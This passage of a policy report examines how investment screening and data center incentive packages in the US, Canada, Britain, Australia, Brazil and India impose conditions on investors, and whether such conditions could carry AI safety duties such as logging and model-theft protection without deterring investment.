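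The effect was stronger for financial investors, for later rounds of funding, and for investors from outside the OECD. Later rounds matter because much of their funding in Europe comes from abroad. Reviews also covered companies that seem to pose no danger. When the Japanese company Sunstar bought Playbrush, a Viennese maker of electronic toothbrushes for children, in 2021, the deal had to go through screening.

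The largest estimates are for foreign direct investment as a whole. *FDI and Investment Screening Mechanisms*, by McCalman and a co-author, uses a gravity model, which predicts the investment between two countries from their size and from whatever separates them, such as distance or legal barriers. The paper treats screening as one more barrier and estimates that it reduces foreign investment by 35 to 37 percent on average, holding everything else constant (what economists call partial equilibrium).

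Everything else does not stay constant, however. When a new barrier keeps some investors out, the opportunities they leave behind become more attractive to those who remain, and conditions in other countries shift too. A general-equilibrium estimate that allows for these adjustments puts the average loss for a country that adopts screening alone at 10 percent of its foreign investment, with a range of 0.2 percent to 33 percent across countries. The 10 percent average is the more relevant of the two figures for a government that wants to know how much investment its own law would deter, but losses vary too widely for the average to be a reliable guide.

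McCalman's model also covers the case in which every country without screening adopts it. The average loss for the new screeners is then 11.4 percent, slightly more than when one country acts alone. Joint adoption leaves investors with fewer alternatives, but it does not reduce the loss in the model, probably because they can still invest at home or in countries that already screened. Joint safety duties would face the same limit if operators could build at home or in countries outside the agreement.

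Researchers have also looked at share prices, since shareholders lose money if fewer foreign buyers are likely to bid. Frattaroli's 2020 study, as summarized by Eichenauer and Wang, found that a French screening decree reduced the value of the companies it covered. Older studies of total investment reached different results. Mistura and Roulet studied 60 countries from 1997 to 2016 and found that screening for reasons other than security had probably deterred investment. Albori and co-authors studied 17 OECD countries from 2012 to 2018 and found no reduction from screening of any kind.

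### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Eichenauer and Wang count deals, so buying 5 percent of a small software company counts as much as taking over a power company. McCalman's model concerns the amount of investment, which a few large deals can dominate. The venture capital study covers investors who are unusually sensitive to the resale value of what they buy. The restrictiveness index compares countries at one point in time, so it also reflects other differences in how attractive those countries are to investors.

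The triple difference compares a newly screened industry with other industries, so it removes any effect that spreads across the whole country. If a strict law on energy companies gave the country a reputation for hostility to buyers and discouraged purchases of food companies too, the method would miss that wider effect. A gravity model can pick up a country-wide effect, but countries that screen may differ from others in ways the model leaves out, and its estimate for screening would then include the effects of those differences.

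None of these studies isolates greenfield projects, which include most new data centers. Eichenauer and Wang leave them out because few countries screen them for security. Bencivelli and colleagues name Australia, Canada and Romania as exceptions, and suggest that governments are reluctant to review projects that bring new jobs.

An investor who buys a company usually wants what it already has, such as its patents, staff or customers, and may find no substitute abroad. An investor who builds a new facility can compare sites before spending much money. A condition could therefore deter builders more than buyers, unless few sites have the power builders need.

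How long obligations last also affects how much investment they deter. After an acquisition review, many buyers have no further contact with the authority, but a data center's logging and testing duties would pass to a later buyer. Eichenauer and Wang point out that conditions can lower a business's resale value because they signal that the government may intervene again.

### Ownership rules in Malaysia and South Africa

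Before these statistical studies, researchers mostly asked investors and officials what had happened. They studied Malaysia's rule tying foreign ownership to exports this way. According to UNCTAD, foreigners could own all of a factory that exported more than 80 percent of its output, but generally only 30 percent of one that exported less than 20 percent. The limit did not affect electronics companies and other exporters, but some studies found that it deterred companies that wanted to sell to Malaysians.

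The Malaysian government relaxed the rule whenever foreign investment weakened, first in the late 1980s and again after the Asian financial crisis of 1997. From July 1998, new foreign investors could own a whole factory regardless of how much it exported. Approved foreign investment was 13.1 billion ringgit that year, fell to 12.3 billion in 1999, and rose to 19.8 billion in 2000.

The jump is weak evidence that the rule had kept investors out. Economies across the region were recovering from the crisis, and a government that relaxes its rules in bad years will usually see investment improve afterward anyway. The decision to relax the rule does show that officials regarded it as an obstacle. They may have deterred fewer investors earlier by not insisting on it. UNCTAD found that Malaysia monitored its requirements less and less, and credited part of the country's success in attracting investors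 to this mild enforcement.

The rule may have deterred local investors more than foreign ones. It required companies to reserve shares for Bumiputera investors, and in 1977 the country's Chinese chambers of commerce called for the repeal of the law behind it. The World Bank later linked falling manufacturing investment and capital outflows to discontent with that law. A study of foreign investment alone would miss any effect on local investors. Similarly, a safety duty covering all data centers could discourage domestic operators as well as foreign ones.

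South Africa's ownership rules were meant to give Black South Africans a share of industries from which apartheid had excluded them. Investors did not rank these rules among the main obstacles to investing. But investor surveys mostly reach companies that invested, so they may have missed the companies with the strongest objections.

Outcomes in individual industries are more informative. The Saudi company Saudi Oger put $391 million into a third mobile phone network despite the conditions attached to the license, because the market was growing and had few competitors. In broadcasting, where foreign ownership was limited, no large global company was present, and foreigners held stakes in only four of the 13 private radio stations. The limits were meant to create domestic media companies, so this was partly the intended result, though some people in the industry blamed the limits for a fall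 in the value of media companies.

South Africa's mining industry is an example of how even a country with rare resources can ask for too much. In August 2002 the press obtained a draft under which Black South Africans would have owned 51 percent of the industry. Share prices of the large mining companies plunged, and the government dropped the figure. Platinum and gold companies meanwhile kept spending billions of rand on expansion, so the prospect of some ownership conditions had not driven them away.

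### Environmental rules and the location of plants

Environmental rules, the closest parallel to a safety obligation, may also deter investment. Economists have long debated the pollution haven hypothesis, which holds that such rules push polluting industries into countries with laxer rules.

In July 2017, China announced a ban on importing certain kinds of waste, including waste paper, because processing it caused pollution. The ban raised costs for Chinese makers of corrugated paper and container board, which depend on pulp from waste paper, but largely spared makers of other paper products, which mostly use wood pulp. *The Impact of a Raw Material Import Ban on Vertical Outward FDI* (Anwar and Sun, 2025) compares the two groups before and after the ban, using company data from 2000 to 2023.

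The ban made affected companies about 16 percent more likely to invest abroad in making their inputs. This is good evidence that an environmental rule can move production. But the companies moved only their pulp supply and could keep making paper in China. The ban also took away a raw material, which is much harsher than requiring companies to keep records or test a product, and it covered one industry in one country. Chile's environmental assessments, a milder burden, had no such visible effect.

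Anwar and Sun also built a model that helps explain why the size of the burden matters. In the model, a company pays a fixed cost to open a plant abroad and can then get its inputs at the foreign price. If inputs are cheaper at home, no company goes. Once the home price rises above the foreign price, the most productive companies leave first, because they sell enough to recover the fixed cost.

In one of the model's invented examples, the foreign price is 2 and the share of companies that invest abroad is ((1 + *d*)/3 − 1)², where *d* is the home price. The share is zero at a home price of 2, 11 percent at 3, 44 percent at 4, and 100 percent at 5. This pattern suggests that a modest new cost may drive nobody away from a host that starts out cheaper than its rivals, but could drive many companies away from a host without that advantage.

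### A host that expects ten projects

Suppose a country expects ten data center projects over the next few years and is considering a new condition. If the condition reduced that number by 12 percent, close to Eichenauer and Wang's lower estimate, the country would get 8.8 projects on average. If it reduced the number by 36 percent, the middle of McCalman's partial-equilibrium range, the country would get 6.4.

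A project either goes ahead or it doesn't, so the number lost also depends on luck. If each company decides independently, the chance that all ten projects go ahead is 28 percent when each has a 12 percent chance of being lost, and about 1 percent when each has a 36 percent chance. After a few years, a government that had lost no projects could not tell whether its condition was harmless or it had been lucky, and a government that had lost one could not be sure the condition was the reason.

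The value of the projects lost may vary even more than their number. Suppose the ten projects are worth $20 billion in total, with one worth $11 billion and nine worth $1 billion each. Losing a small project would mean giving up 5 percent of the money, while losing the large one would mean giving up 55 percent. Eichenauer and Wang found that screening mainly deterred small deals, but they studied purchases of stakes in existing companies, so the finding may not hold for data centers. The owner of the largest data center project may be the investor with the most offers from other countries.

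The 12 percent figure describes acquisitions in newly screened industries, and the 36 percent figure describes foreign investment of all kinds before other investors and countries adjust, so neither is a forecast for data centers. Both concern security screening, where the main burden is not knowing whether officials will approve. A reporting duty with published terms would create less uncertainty, and its burden would depend on what it required. Bans and pauses on new data centers do not supply a better figure, because they stop projects instead of attaching conditions to them.

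It is also unrealistic to assume that investment decisions in this industry are independent. Ten projects may involve only three or four operators, and those operators may share the same large customers. The country could keep all ten projects if none of these companies objects to a condition, but a single objection could lose it several at once.

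## How investment screening imposes and enforces conditions

Whether a condition drives an investor away depends partly on how officials negotiate it and how strictly they enforce it. Screening authorities regularly negotiate and enforce conditions, so a government that wants a data center operator to report its compute or keep logs might turn to its screening office first. The United States and Canada are the most useful cases because the American authority publishes yearly figures on its agreements and Canada has been collecting promises from foreign investors since 1974.

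### What brings an investment under review

The American investment screening authority is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, or CFIUS. The Treasury chairs it, and its members include the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. Filing is mandatory for certain transactions and voluntary for the rest, according to CFIUS's report to Congress for 2025.

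Companies file voluntarily because the committee can also review unreported deals, with no time limit, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out. A buyer that doesn't file may have to sell the business years later. Clearance gives the buyer a "safe harbor," meaning the government will not review the deal again unless the companies gave it false information or seriously broke a mitigation agreement. In 2025 officials identified thousands of possible unreported deals, investigated 90 of them, opened formal inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine.

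CFIUS traditionally could review only deals involving an existing "US business," so foreigners could often buy land near a military base without a review, according to Cooley's *The America First Investment Policy* (2025). The committee can now also review real estate deals near listed military installations or within certain ports. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advises developers to check whether a site is covered before choosing it, and to allow time for a review if they bring in foreign capital or partners.

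Canada runs two kinds of review under Justice Canada's *Investment Canada Act* (1985). The first is an economic review of whether a foreigner's purchase of a large Canadian business is likely to be of "net benefit" to the country. The second covers investments by non-Canadians that could harm national security.

Britain relies on mandatory filing in 17 sensitive sectors. A buyer must notify the government when its shares or votes in a company pass 25, 50 or 75 percent, according to Reed Smith's *National Security and Investment Act 2021*. The rule applies to British buyers too. Buyers with British links featured in 52 percent of the cases that officials called in for closer scrutiny in 2025–26, against 30 percent for Chinese and 23 percent for American ones, according to RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*. (One deal can involve buyers from several countries.)

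### Tests and deadlines

CFIUS may consider only national security. The law lists ten factors, including effects on critical infrastructure, critical technologies and American technological leadership, and lets the committee or the President consider any others they think appropriate. But the committee can impose conditions only to reduce a risk that arises from the transaction itself. It also closes a case without conditions if other laws already deal with the risk adequately.

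A company can submit a short declaration, which the committee must answer within 30 days, or a full notice. A full notice starts a 45-day review. The committee can add an investigation of up to 45 days and then refer the case to the President, who has 15 days to decide. The whole process takes at most 105 days unless the deadlines are paused. In 2025 they were paused for more than 120 days in total when the agencies' funding lapsed. Not counting those days, the committee cleared 67 percent of transactions in the first stage.

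Canada's economic review takes 45 days, which the minister can extend by 30 days, and then further with the investor's consent. Reviews have averaged 70 to 100 days, according to Davies' *Investment Canada Act*. Investors offer undertakings on matters such as capital spending, research in Canada and charitable contributions, few of which relate to security. The security review is narrower. Officials told a parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that they consider the effects on defense, the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, the security of critical infrastructure, and the risk of foreign surveillance and espionage.

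### How officials and investors agree on terms

When CFIUS finds a risk, it proposes mitigation measures, and the companies often withdraw their notice to gain time to consider them. Companies withdrew 61 of the notices filed in 2025 and refiled 51 of them. They abandoned seven of the other deals because the committee could find no adequate measures or because they rejected the ones it proposed, and three for commercial reasons. The committee cleared 15 notices with mitigation agreements, about 7 percent of the year's total.

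Some of the measures in these agreements resemble what a host might ask of a data center operator. The company may have to limit access to authorized people, keep its networks separate from the investor's, or get the government's consent before changing where it stores data. It may also have to appoint a government-approved security officer, report every year, and pay for independent audits. The monitoring agencies can demand information and inspect the site. A duty to keep customer logs would be familiar to an operator that accepted such terms, although logging concerns the customers and most of these measures restrict the foreign owner.

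In a Canadian security review, the government sends the investor a summary of its concerns, and the investor drafts undertakings to address each one. Officials try to comment within five business days and expect a reply within five more. The ministers of industry and public safety must both be satisfied before the investment can go ahead on those terms. The *Administrative Note on National Security Undertakings* from the industry ministry, ISED, warns that officials will generally not accept phrases such as "intends to" or "plans to."

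Under the guidance, the investor may also later have to report periodically, open its premises and systems to officials, and pay for an outside monitor whom the minister appoints. The undertaking can last indefinitely, but the investor can ask for changes or release, normally once a year. The minister's explicit power to accept these undertakings is recent, and Blakes (2026) expects it to help favorable investments go ahead on terms that protect security. Davies counts 30 security reviews in 2024–25 that went beyond the initial check. In six, the investor abandoned the deal or had to sell, and in another six, the investor got clearance in return for commitments.

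Officials have the most bargaining power before they approve a deal, but investors know that the government wants the project. A government that has spent months attracting an operator will find it hard to threaten to reject the deal over the wording of a requirement to keep logs.

### Canada's long experience with promises

Canada's first screening law, the Foreign Investment Review Act of 1974, went further than most current ones. Foreigners needed approval to take over a Canadian business or to start a new one unrelated to their existing business there. The Cabinet could approve an investment only if it was likely to bring "significant benefit" to Canada.

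James Spence, a lawyer who had advised the review agency, describes how the reviews worked in *Canada's Foreign Investment Review Act and the Problem of Industrial Policy* (1984). Agency staff consulted other departments and the affected provinces, then told the applicant where the plan looked weak. The applicant would improve it, often by giving undertakings. Getty Oil, for example, promised 50 percent Canadian ownership of the combined business within five years and more than $1 billion of exploration and development over ten. In principle the Cabinet decided every case, and critics often pointed out that this included the opening of a hot dog stand.

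The agency decided 984 applications in 1982–83 and allowed 94 percent of them. It expected the approved investments to create 25,545 jobs. That figure is the total investors planned at approval, so it does not measure how many people they later hired. For instance, a French roofing company promised 25 jobs, but only if its sales reached a projected volume.

When investors did not meet their undertakings, the agency had few good options. A court could order a company to comply, but Spence doubted that judges would order a business to hire or invest when its market had shrunk. Ordering the company to stop operating until it complied might hurt Canada more than the broken undertaking did. By 1984 the agency had never taken an investor to court. It apparently negotiated new undertakings instead, which irritated investors because they saw no end to the bargaining.

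The law also had gaps. A foreign company already operating in Canada could build another plant in the same line of business without a review. Others avoided the agency by taking 49 percent of a venture and leaving 51 percent to a Canadian partner. The government liked these ventures because it wanted Canadian ownership, but a government that wanted safety obligations would lose its chance to impose them.

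In 1985 Parliament replaced the law with the Investment Canada Act, which kept the reviews but relaxed them, according to a Canadian House of Commons committee. Under the new act the government eventually sued an investor for allegedly breaking its undertakings. Davies reports that the two sides settled, and the investor gave new, stronger undertakings on jobs and production. The threat of a judgment may have won better terms than negotiation would have, but the lawsuit still ended in new promises, as the old agency's disputes had.

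Canadian guidelines also excuse an investor whose failure clearly results from factors beyond its control. This is reasonable for a jobs target, since a company cannot control how much customers buy. A data center operator can keep logs even in a bad market, so it would have a much weaker excuse for breaking a logging duty. Enforcement would still be awkward, because shutting down a data center to punish bad record-keeping would cut off its customers and deprive the host of the capacity it wanted. Fines do less damage, but in Canada they require a court order, and ISED wanted larger ones because the amounts had been set decades earlier.

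Recent undertakings can last much longer than the three years that had been usual. In July 2024, after a seven-month economic review, Canada allowed Glencore, a Swiss mining group, to buy the steelmaking coal business of Teck, a Canadian company. Goodmans' *Canadian Government's Approval of Glencore/Teck and a Ministerial Statement* lists undertakings of five years on jobs, ten on management and 26 on the environment. Glencore also promised to spend another $350 million on restoring and closing mine sites, and to remain financially responsible for environmental obligations until 2050 even if it sells the mines.

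This undertaking is the closest Canadian precedent for a safety obligation, because it protects people from harm and continues after a change of owner. However, Glencore could hardly threaten to mine the coal elsewhere, and it is too early to know whether the company will comply. The minister also obtained a promise from the seller, Teck, to reinvest much of the proceeds in copper, but Goodmans doubts that the law provides for enforcing a seller's promise.

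### Monitoring and penalties

At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 mitigation agreements and conditions. Agencies made 40 site visits that year, down from 79 in 2024, according to Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*. On these visits, they interviewed staff, inspected records and checked who could reach sensitive systems. If each visit covered a different agreement, each agreement would be visited about once every six years at the 2025 rate. Periodic reports, outside auditors and monitors provide some oversight between visits, often at the companies' expense.

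The 2025 report discloses no fines, but Pillsbury cautions that there may still have been some. CFIUS formally found noncompliance twice, both times with mandatory filing rules rather than mitigation agreements, and it acknowledges that many breaches bring no penalty. Because the law keeps cases confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether companies mostly comply or officials mostly miss the breaches. Confidentiality makes investors more willing to share information, but it would be a drawback for a safety obligation because other governments and the public would also want to know whether an operator was complying.

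American policy has also moved away from the ongoing obligations that a data center would need. The White House's *Memorandum on America First Investment Policy* (2025) says the government will stop using "open-ended" mitigation agreements for investments from foreign adversary countries, including China. It adds that agreements should generally consist of concrete actions that companies can finish within a set time, rather than "perpetual and expensive compliance obligations." Installing a secure door would meet that standard, but logging would not, because it has to continue as long as the data center has customers.

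The policy cannot explain the whole fall in mitigation, which began before the memorandum. CFIUS cleared 14 percent of notices with mitigation in 2022, 15 percent in 2023, 8 percent in 2024 and 7 percent in 2025. Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026), which gives the earlier figures, finds no proof that the policy caused the latest decline, and notes that the committee used some form of measures, including temporary ones, in 25 cases in each of 2024 and 2025. The administration has also revisited agreements that its predecessor made, according to Freshfields. An undertaking can therefore lose its force when the government changes its position, even if the investor has done nothing wrong.

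European authorities also use conditions sparingly. In the EU, 86 percent of screening decisions in 2024 cleared the deal without conditions. Britain called in 4.4 percent of the notified deals it reviewed in 2025–26 and issued nine final orders, only one of which blocked a deal. In 2025, Britain required the buyer of Oxford Nanoscience to keep making the company's products in Britain and supplying them from there. British officials imposed this as a security measure, but decades ago a host country could have imposed it as a performance requirement to protect local industry.

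### How data centers come under screening

Few screening laws originally mentioned data centers, but several governments have added them or plan to. Since October 2020 the Netherlands has required buyers, including Dutch and other EU buyers, to give notice when they acquire 30 percent or more of the voting rights in a data center with at least 50 megawatts of installed capacity. Germany screens investments in data centers as small as 3.5 megawatts. Freshfields, which describes both rules, knows of no public case in which the Dutch authorities blocked a data center deal or imposed conditions on one.

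Any large AI site is well above these thresholds. The one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi will have 20 times the capacity set by the Dutch threshold and more than 280 times the German minimum. Because the thresholds are based on electrical capacity, they apply equally to a site that trains AI models and one that stores bank records. A government that wanted to screen only AI sites would have to ask what the computers are used for.

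In Britain, data center deals currently require notification only if the data center serves certain public bodies. In March 2026 the UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), a response to a public consultation, confirmed plans to update the rules. Mishcon de Reya's *National Security and Investment Act* says the new rules will cover all data centers run by third parties, along with certain cloud providers. Ministers considered a threshold exempting less important sites, but they feared it would miss small ones that do critical work. As of September 2026, the change still needed legislation. The new category appears to exclude companies that run data centers only for their own AI models, although the separate rules on AI companies might apply to them.

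The United States has no megawatt threshold for screening data center investments. A data center can come under CFIUS review because it counts as critical infrastructure, holds Americans' sensitive personal data, serves the government or stands near a military site, according to Morgan Lewis' *Legal and National Security Hurdles Facing Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (2026). A foreign state's investment fund can sometimes stay outside CFIUS's authority by taking a stake without a board seat, voting rights or access to technical information. China's security review law does not mention data centers but is broad enough to cover them. Freshfields has found no public case of intervention.

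India, by contrast, lets foreigners own all of a data center under an "automatic route" that requires no prior government approval. An operator that dislikes a screening country's conditions could compare them with India's terms, so a strict review is more likely to deter investment when other host countries don't conduct one.

### Whether AI safety counts as security

A screening authority can impose safety obligations only for purposes that its law allows. The eleventh factor in the American law is open-ended, and a 2022 executive order tells CFIUS to consider cybersecurity and sensitive data. The committee also considers whether a deal could help third parties get sensitive technology. A stolen AI model that helps its new owners attack computer networks would be a security problem on any ordinary reading, so there is a good case that the law allows a duty to protect models against theft.

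Britain's draft investment screening rules would extend the duty to notify the government to buyers of companies that work on systems used to test AI safety, according to McDermott's *UK Reforms National Security and Investment Regime*. Some respondents to the consultation wanted the testing rules to cover only sensitive work, such as safety and security tests of the most advanced models. The government agreed to reconsider which kinds of testing matter for national security. But these rules concern who may buy a company that does the testing, and they give officials no reason to demand that every tenant in a data center test its models.

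The main obstacle in the United States is that CFIUS can impose conditions only to address risks that arise from the transaction. If a foreign company buys an operator whose tenants already train powerful models without checking them for dangerous abilities, the purchase adds no danger, so CFIUS has no ground to require tests. But if the new owner could secretly copy the tenants' models for its home government, the purchase would create that danger, and CFIUS could require access controls and records of who used which system.

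The same reasoning could support keeping customer logs. If the operator's home government could order it to hide what a customer did, the host has a security reason to want copies on its own territory. That argument is weaker when the operator comes from a close ally and does not apply to a domestic operator.

A screening law protects the country that passed it. When harm could fall abroad, an authority applying the law therefore has reason to ask for too little, like the government in the earlier example that counted only its own share of the benefit.

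Authorities could still interpret security more broadly. They already look beyond who owns the building, and RUSI's account of British cases describes concerns that go well beyond traditional national security. But investors could then no longer predict what officials might ask for, and the estimates of deterrence suggest that uncertainty is one of the main drawbacks of screening.

The legal case for conditions is strongest when they protect models from theft, reasonable for logging and compute reporting where foreign control makes the records less reliable, and weak for safety tests aimed at accidents. Canada's economic review avoids the need to tie conditions to security because it uses a "net benefit" test, as Glencore's environmental promises show. But that review applies to purchases of large existing businesses, and few countries have anything like it.

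### What a screening condition would miss

Even where the legal grounds are sound, a screening authority may not be able to review a deal. Greenfield investments are generally outside CFIUS's jurisdiction, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Announces America First Investment Policy*, though the Trump administration promised in its 2025 memorandum to seek more authority over them. The Dutch threshold applies to acquisitions, so a foreign company that builds a 500-megawatt site could escape a review that the buyer of a 50-megawatt site would face. Governments can choose to screen new businesses, as Canada did under its 1974 law, but they then have to handle many small cases.

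The review also happens at a single point in time. Suppose an operator wins approval for a site in 2027, when its customers are banks and weather services, and in 2030 leases most of it to an AI developer. Because no shares change hands, most systems would not review the site again. In the United States the safe harbor would protect the operator unless it had misled officials or broken an agreement. The host would have needed to ask for terms suited to an AI tenant in 2027.

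A well-drafted undertaking could address part of this. The operator could promise to log all customers, including future ones, and to notify the government before running any computing job above a stated size. Canada's guidance allows undertakings with no end date, but officials would have to define the size in a way that still made sense years later, after chips had improved.

Such an undertaking would still bind only the operator that gave it. A tenant that wanted to avoid logging could move to another operator in the same city, one that had built its own site or had never needed a review. The host would keep the investment, but the operator that accepted the condition would lose a customer for complying.

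## What governments already require of data center projects

Investment screening offices rarely review new sites, so they set few of the terms that data centers operate under. Energy, planning and tax officials set many more, usually in exchange for something the project needs, such as a grid connection or a tax break. The government whose companies design the chips also sets terms, because it can block their export.

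Britain, Australia, Brazil and India have all drawn up conditions and rewards for data centers since 2025. None has yet adopted a condition in these packages that requires anyone to test or monitor an AI model or report an incident involving one, and only Australia has proposed something similar.

| Package | Main terms | What the project gets | Who decides | Duties concerning AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
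| Britain's covenant (October 2026) | Energy costs, community investment, efficiency, jobs, security | Faster grid connection, planning help | Ministers | None |
| Australia's expectations (March 2026) | Clean power, water, skills, computing for researchers | Priority in federal assessments | Federal regulators | None |
| Australia's proposed standards (September 2026) | New clean power, grid and water costs | One national framework for approvals | To be settled in legislation | Safety baselines and incident reports for companies that train models |
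| Brazil's Redata (2025 terms) | Clean power, water limit, domestic capacity, research | Relief from federal taxes on equipment | Tax authority | None |
| India's tax holiday (2026 budget) | Local reseller for Indian customers | No tax on global cloud income until 2047 | Tax authority | None |

### Britain offers grid connections

Developers in Britain can wait years for permission to connect to the grid, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). The country has about 2 gigawatts of data center capacity, and the government wants 6 gigawatts for AI by 2030.

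HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) offers extra help to "strategic" data centers that meet five tests. They must cover the energy costs they create, invest in the surrounding community, meet environmental standards, create jobs and support national security. The government only encourages other data centers to meet the tests. It presents the arrangement as a trade of "faster and more certain delivery" for responsible development (quoted in Woollacott, *Data Centre Covenant*, 2026).

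Few of the tests are numerical. One is that new sites should reach a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or lower, meaning that cooling and everything else may use at most 0.3 units of electricity for every unit the computers use. An inspector could check this with a meter. A strategic developer must also agree a Local Benefit Plan with the community, but the covenant requires only "substantial investment" linked to the size of the project, so each council will have to negotiate the amount.

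Jobs are a weak reason to want a data center. Clark and colleagues cite a £10 billion campus in Blyth, in northeast England, that should create 400 permanent jobs on site, or one for every £25 million. A hiring target like those in Malaysia or Ireland would bring a host very little, which helps explain why the government also wants payments to the community.

The reward is more concrete. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), a new committee of ministers can reserve grid capacity for a strategic project, reassign connections that other projects give up, and help the developer take over someone else's connection contract. A few "exceptionally strategic" sites could generate their own power until they are connected to the grid.

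The covenant does not set a penalty for missing a test. Ministers can refuse to connect a site to the grid, but they lose much of their leverage once it is connected, even though duties such as annual reports on energy and water continue for as long as the site runs. A logging duty that developers accepted in return for a connection would have the same weakness unless the government kept the right to cut off the site's electricity.

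No developer could qualify when the covenant came out, because the government had not yet defined "strategic." Lawyers told Law360 that this uncertainty could complicate investment decisions (*UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions*). Campaigners object that the covenant is too weak. One told Alexander (2026), in *'Completely lacking in teeth'*, that Britain was "rolling out the red carpet" while other countries cracked down.

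Britain also has five AI Growth Zones, areas where large data centers get quicker connections and cheaper electricity. The government expects them to cut the wait for power by up to five years, according to Mondaq's *AI Growth Zones in the UK to promote AI data centre investment*. It mentioned up to £20 billion of investment when it announced the northeast zone. But *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) summarizes research by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, which found that the figure was an official estimate rather than committed money. Ten data centers in the region already had planning permission six months before the announcement. EuropeanPowell advised on that research, but the permission dates are easy to check. If they are right, the government rewarded projects developers had already planned, and it could have asked for more in return.

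Britain negotiated its older terms with the industry. Data centers that join a climate agreement pay less energy tax if they meet an efficiency target, currently a 14.5 percent improvement on 2022 by the end of 2030. *Data Centres Climate Change Agreement Target Periods 7* (techUK, 2025) reports that techUK, the industry group, proposed this target as a counteroffer to the government's, so companies may have expected to reach it anyway.

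The energy regulator, Ofgem, is trying to clear the queue for grid connections. *Demand Connections Reform* (Whiter, 2026) describes Ofgem's July 2026 drafts, which include a commitment fee for data centers and milestones for projects in the queue. The fee would make it expensive to hold a place without intending to build.

### Australia moves from expectations to law

Australia began with a voluntary list, *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers*, which the Australian Government published in March 2026. Developers should pay for new clean power and their share of grid costs, report on their water use, train local workers, and give Australian researchers and start-ups computing capacity on favorable terms. They should also restrict physical and digital access to authorized people. Federal regulators prioritize proposals that fit the list, so developers that ignore it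 risk a slower decision but not a fine.

Industry groups broadly welcomed the list but wanted more detail on how it would work, according to IT Brief Australia's *Australian data centres welcome AI rules, seek clarity* (2026). Nine days after the list's release, the AI company Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with the government. In the Australian Government's text, Anthropic undertakes to align its Australian operations with the expectations. It also plans technical exchanges with the country's AI Safety Institute. AAP's *AI giant Anthropic signs safety pact with Australia* reports that the company would share findings on AI risks and take part in safety evaluations.

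The memorandum put data center terms and AI safety in one document, but it has no legal effect and gives Anthropic no preference in regulatory decisions. Anthropic also gave up little by signing. Internal papers later released by the Australian Government show that officials had consulted the company while drafting the expectations, and ministers welcomed its promise as one about "any future" operations. Officials compared the memorandum to a "head agreement", a framework that later, more detailed deals could fill in.

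The voluntary approach did not last long. On July 15, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory standards for large data centers, including a rule that operators put as much power into the grid as they use (Gilbert + Tobin, *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres*, 2026). In August, federal and state leaders agreed that standards on energy, water and land use should be mandatory (Victorian Government, *The Sustainable Data Centre Action Plan*, 2026). A public consultation followed in September, and Mills expects legislation in early 2027 (*Data Center Rules Proposed for Sites Above 30MW*, 2026).

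The proposal would require operators of sites of 30 megawatts or more to finance enough new renewable generation to cover their demand, pay for their own grid connections, and cut their electricity use when the grid is under strain.

*Getting it right* (2026), the consultation paper from the Australian prime minister's department (PM&C), has a separate set of conditions for AI training. Companies that train advanced models in Australia would have to meet binding safety and security baselines and tell federal authorities about "reportable AI incidents," according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026).

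This part of the proposal would bind the company that trains the model, which is often a tenant. That avoids the problem that data center operators usually cannot see what their tenants are doing. But training is easy to move. While a chatbot answers faster from a nearby data center, Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that training depends much less on location. Australia would be placing its strictest AI duties on the work that can most easily go elsewhere. Albanese acknowledged that trying to legislate for every risk could leave Australia "missing out on investment altogether."

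*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examines the rules on general-purpose AI in 19 countries and the European Union, none of which hosts a developer of the most advanced models. Only 22 percent of the provisions it found were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions required model developers to have their models evaluated. The lack of AI safety terms in data center deals is therefore part of a wider lack of binding AI rules, and a host government that wanted such terms could rarely copy them from its own laws.

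### Tax breaks in Brazil and India

Brazil's terms were easier to measure. In September 2025 its government created a tax regime called Redata through Provisional Measure 1,318. A company that joined could buy servers and other equipment free of several federal taxes. In return it had to do four things:

- run entirely on clean or renewable electricity;
- use no more than 0.05 liters of water per kilowatt-hour;
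- offer at least 10 percent of its capacity to the domestic market;
- invest 2 percent of the value of the tax-free equipment in research and development in Brazil.

The last two are classic performance requirements, and the research condition resembles the one India set in the 1980s. Brazil's condition requires spending, which officials can check in the accounts, but spending does not guarantee that anyone there learns much.

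A provisional measure takes effect at once but expires unless Congress turns it into law. This one expired in February 2026, when the Chamber of Deputies had just passed a replacement bill but the Senate had not yet voted on it. Investors who had planned on the tax relief could no longer count on it, and the government lost the conditions attached to it. Brazil's best-known project, a data center for TikTok in the state of Ceará, was less exposed because its planned site is in an export processing zone with its own tax exemptions.

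India asks for much less. Its February 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on income from serving customers worldwide from Indian data centers. The companies must sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller, which keeps some of the business with a local company.

Large investors had committed to India before the budget. Google announced a $15 billion AI hub there in October 2025, and Microsoft promised $17.5 billion in December. Both may have hoped for favorable tax treatment, but India will still give up some tax revenue on projects it would have had anyway. The government could use the tax holiday as leverage. Companies must claim the exemption every year, so the government could make each year's relief depend on proper records, which it cannot do with a grid connection it has already granted.

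### Reports that officials already receive

Data centers already report a good deal to governments, though mostly about resource use and cyberattacks. In the EU, data centers that demand at least 500 kilowatts of power must submit data on their energy and water efficiency. A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development* reports that officials keep this data confidential, and that compliance is low even though operators already have the figures. EU operators must also register with their national cybersecurity agency.

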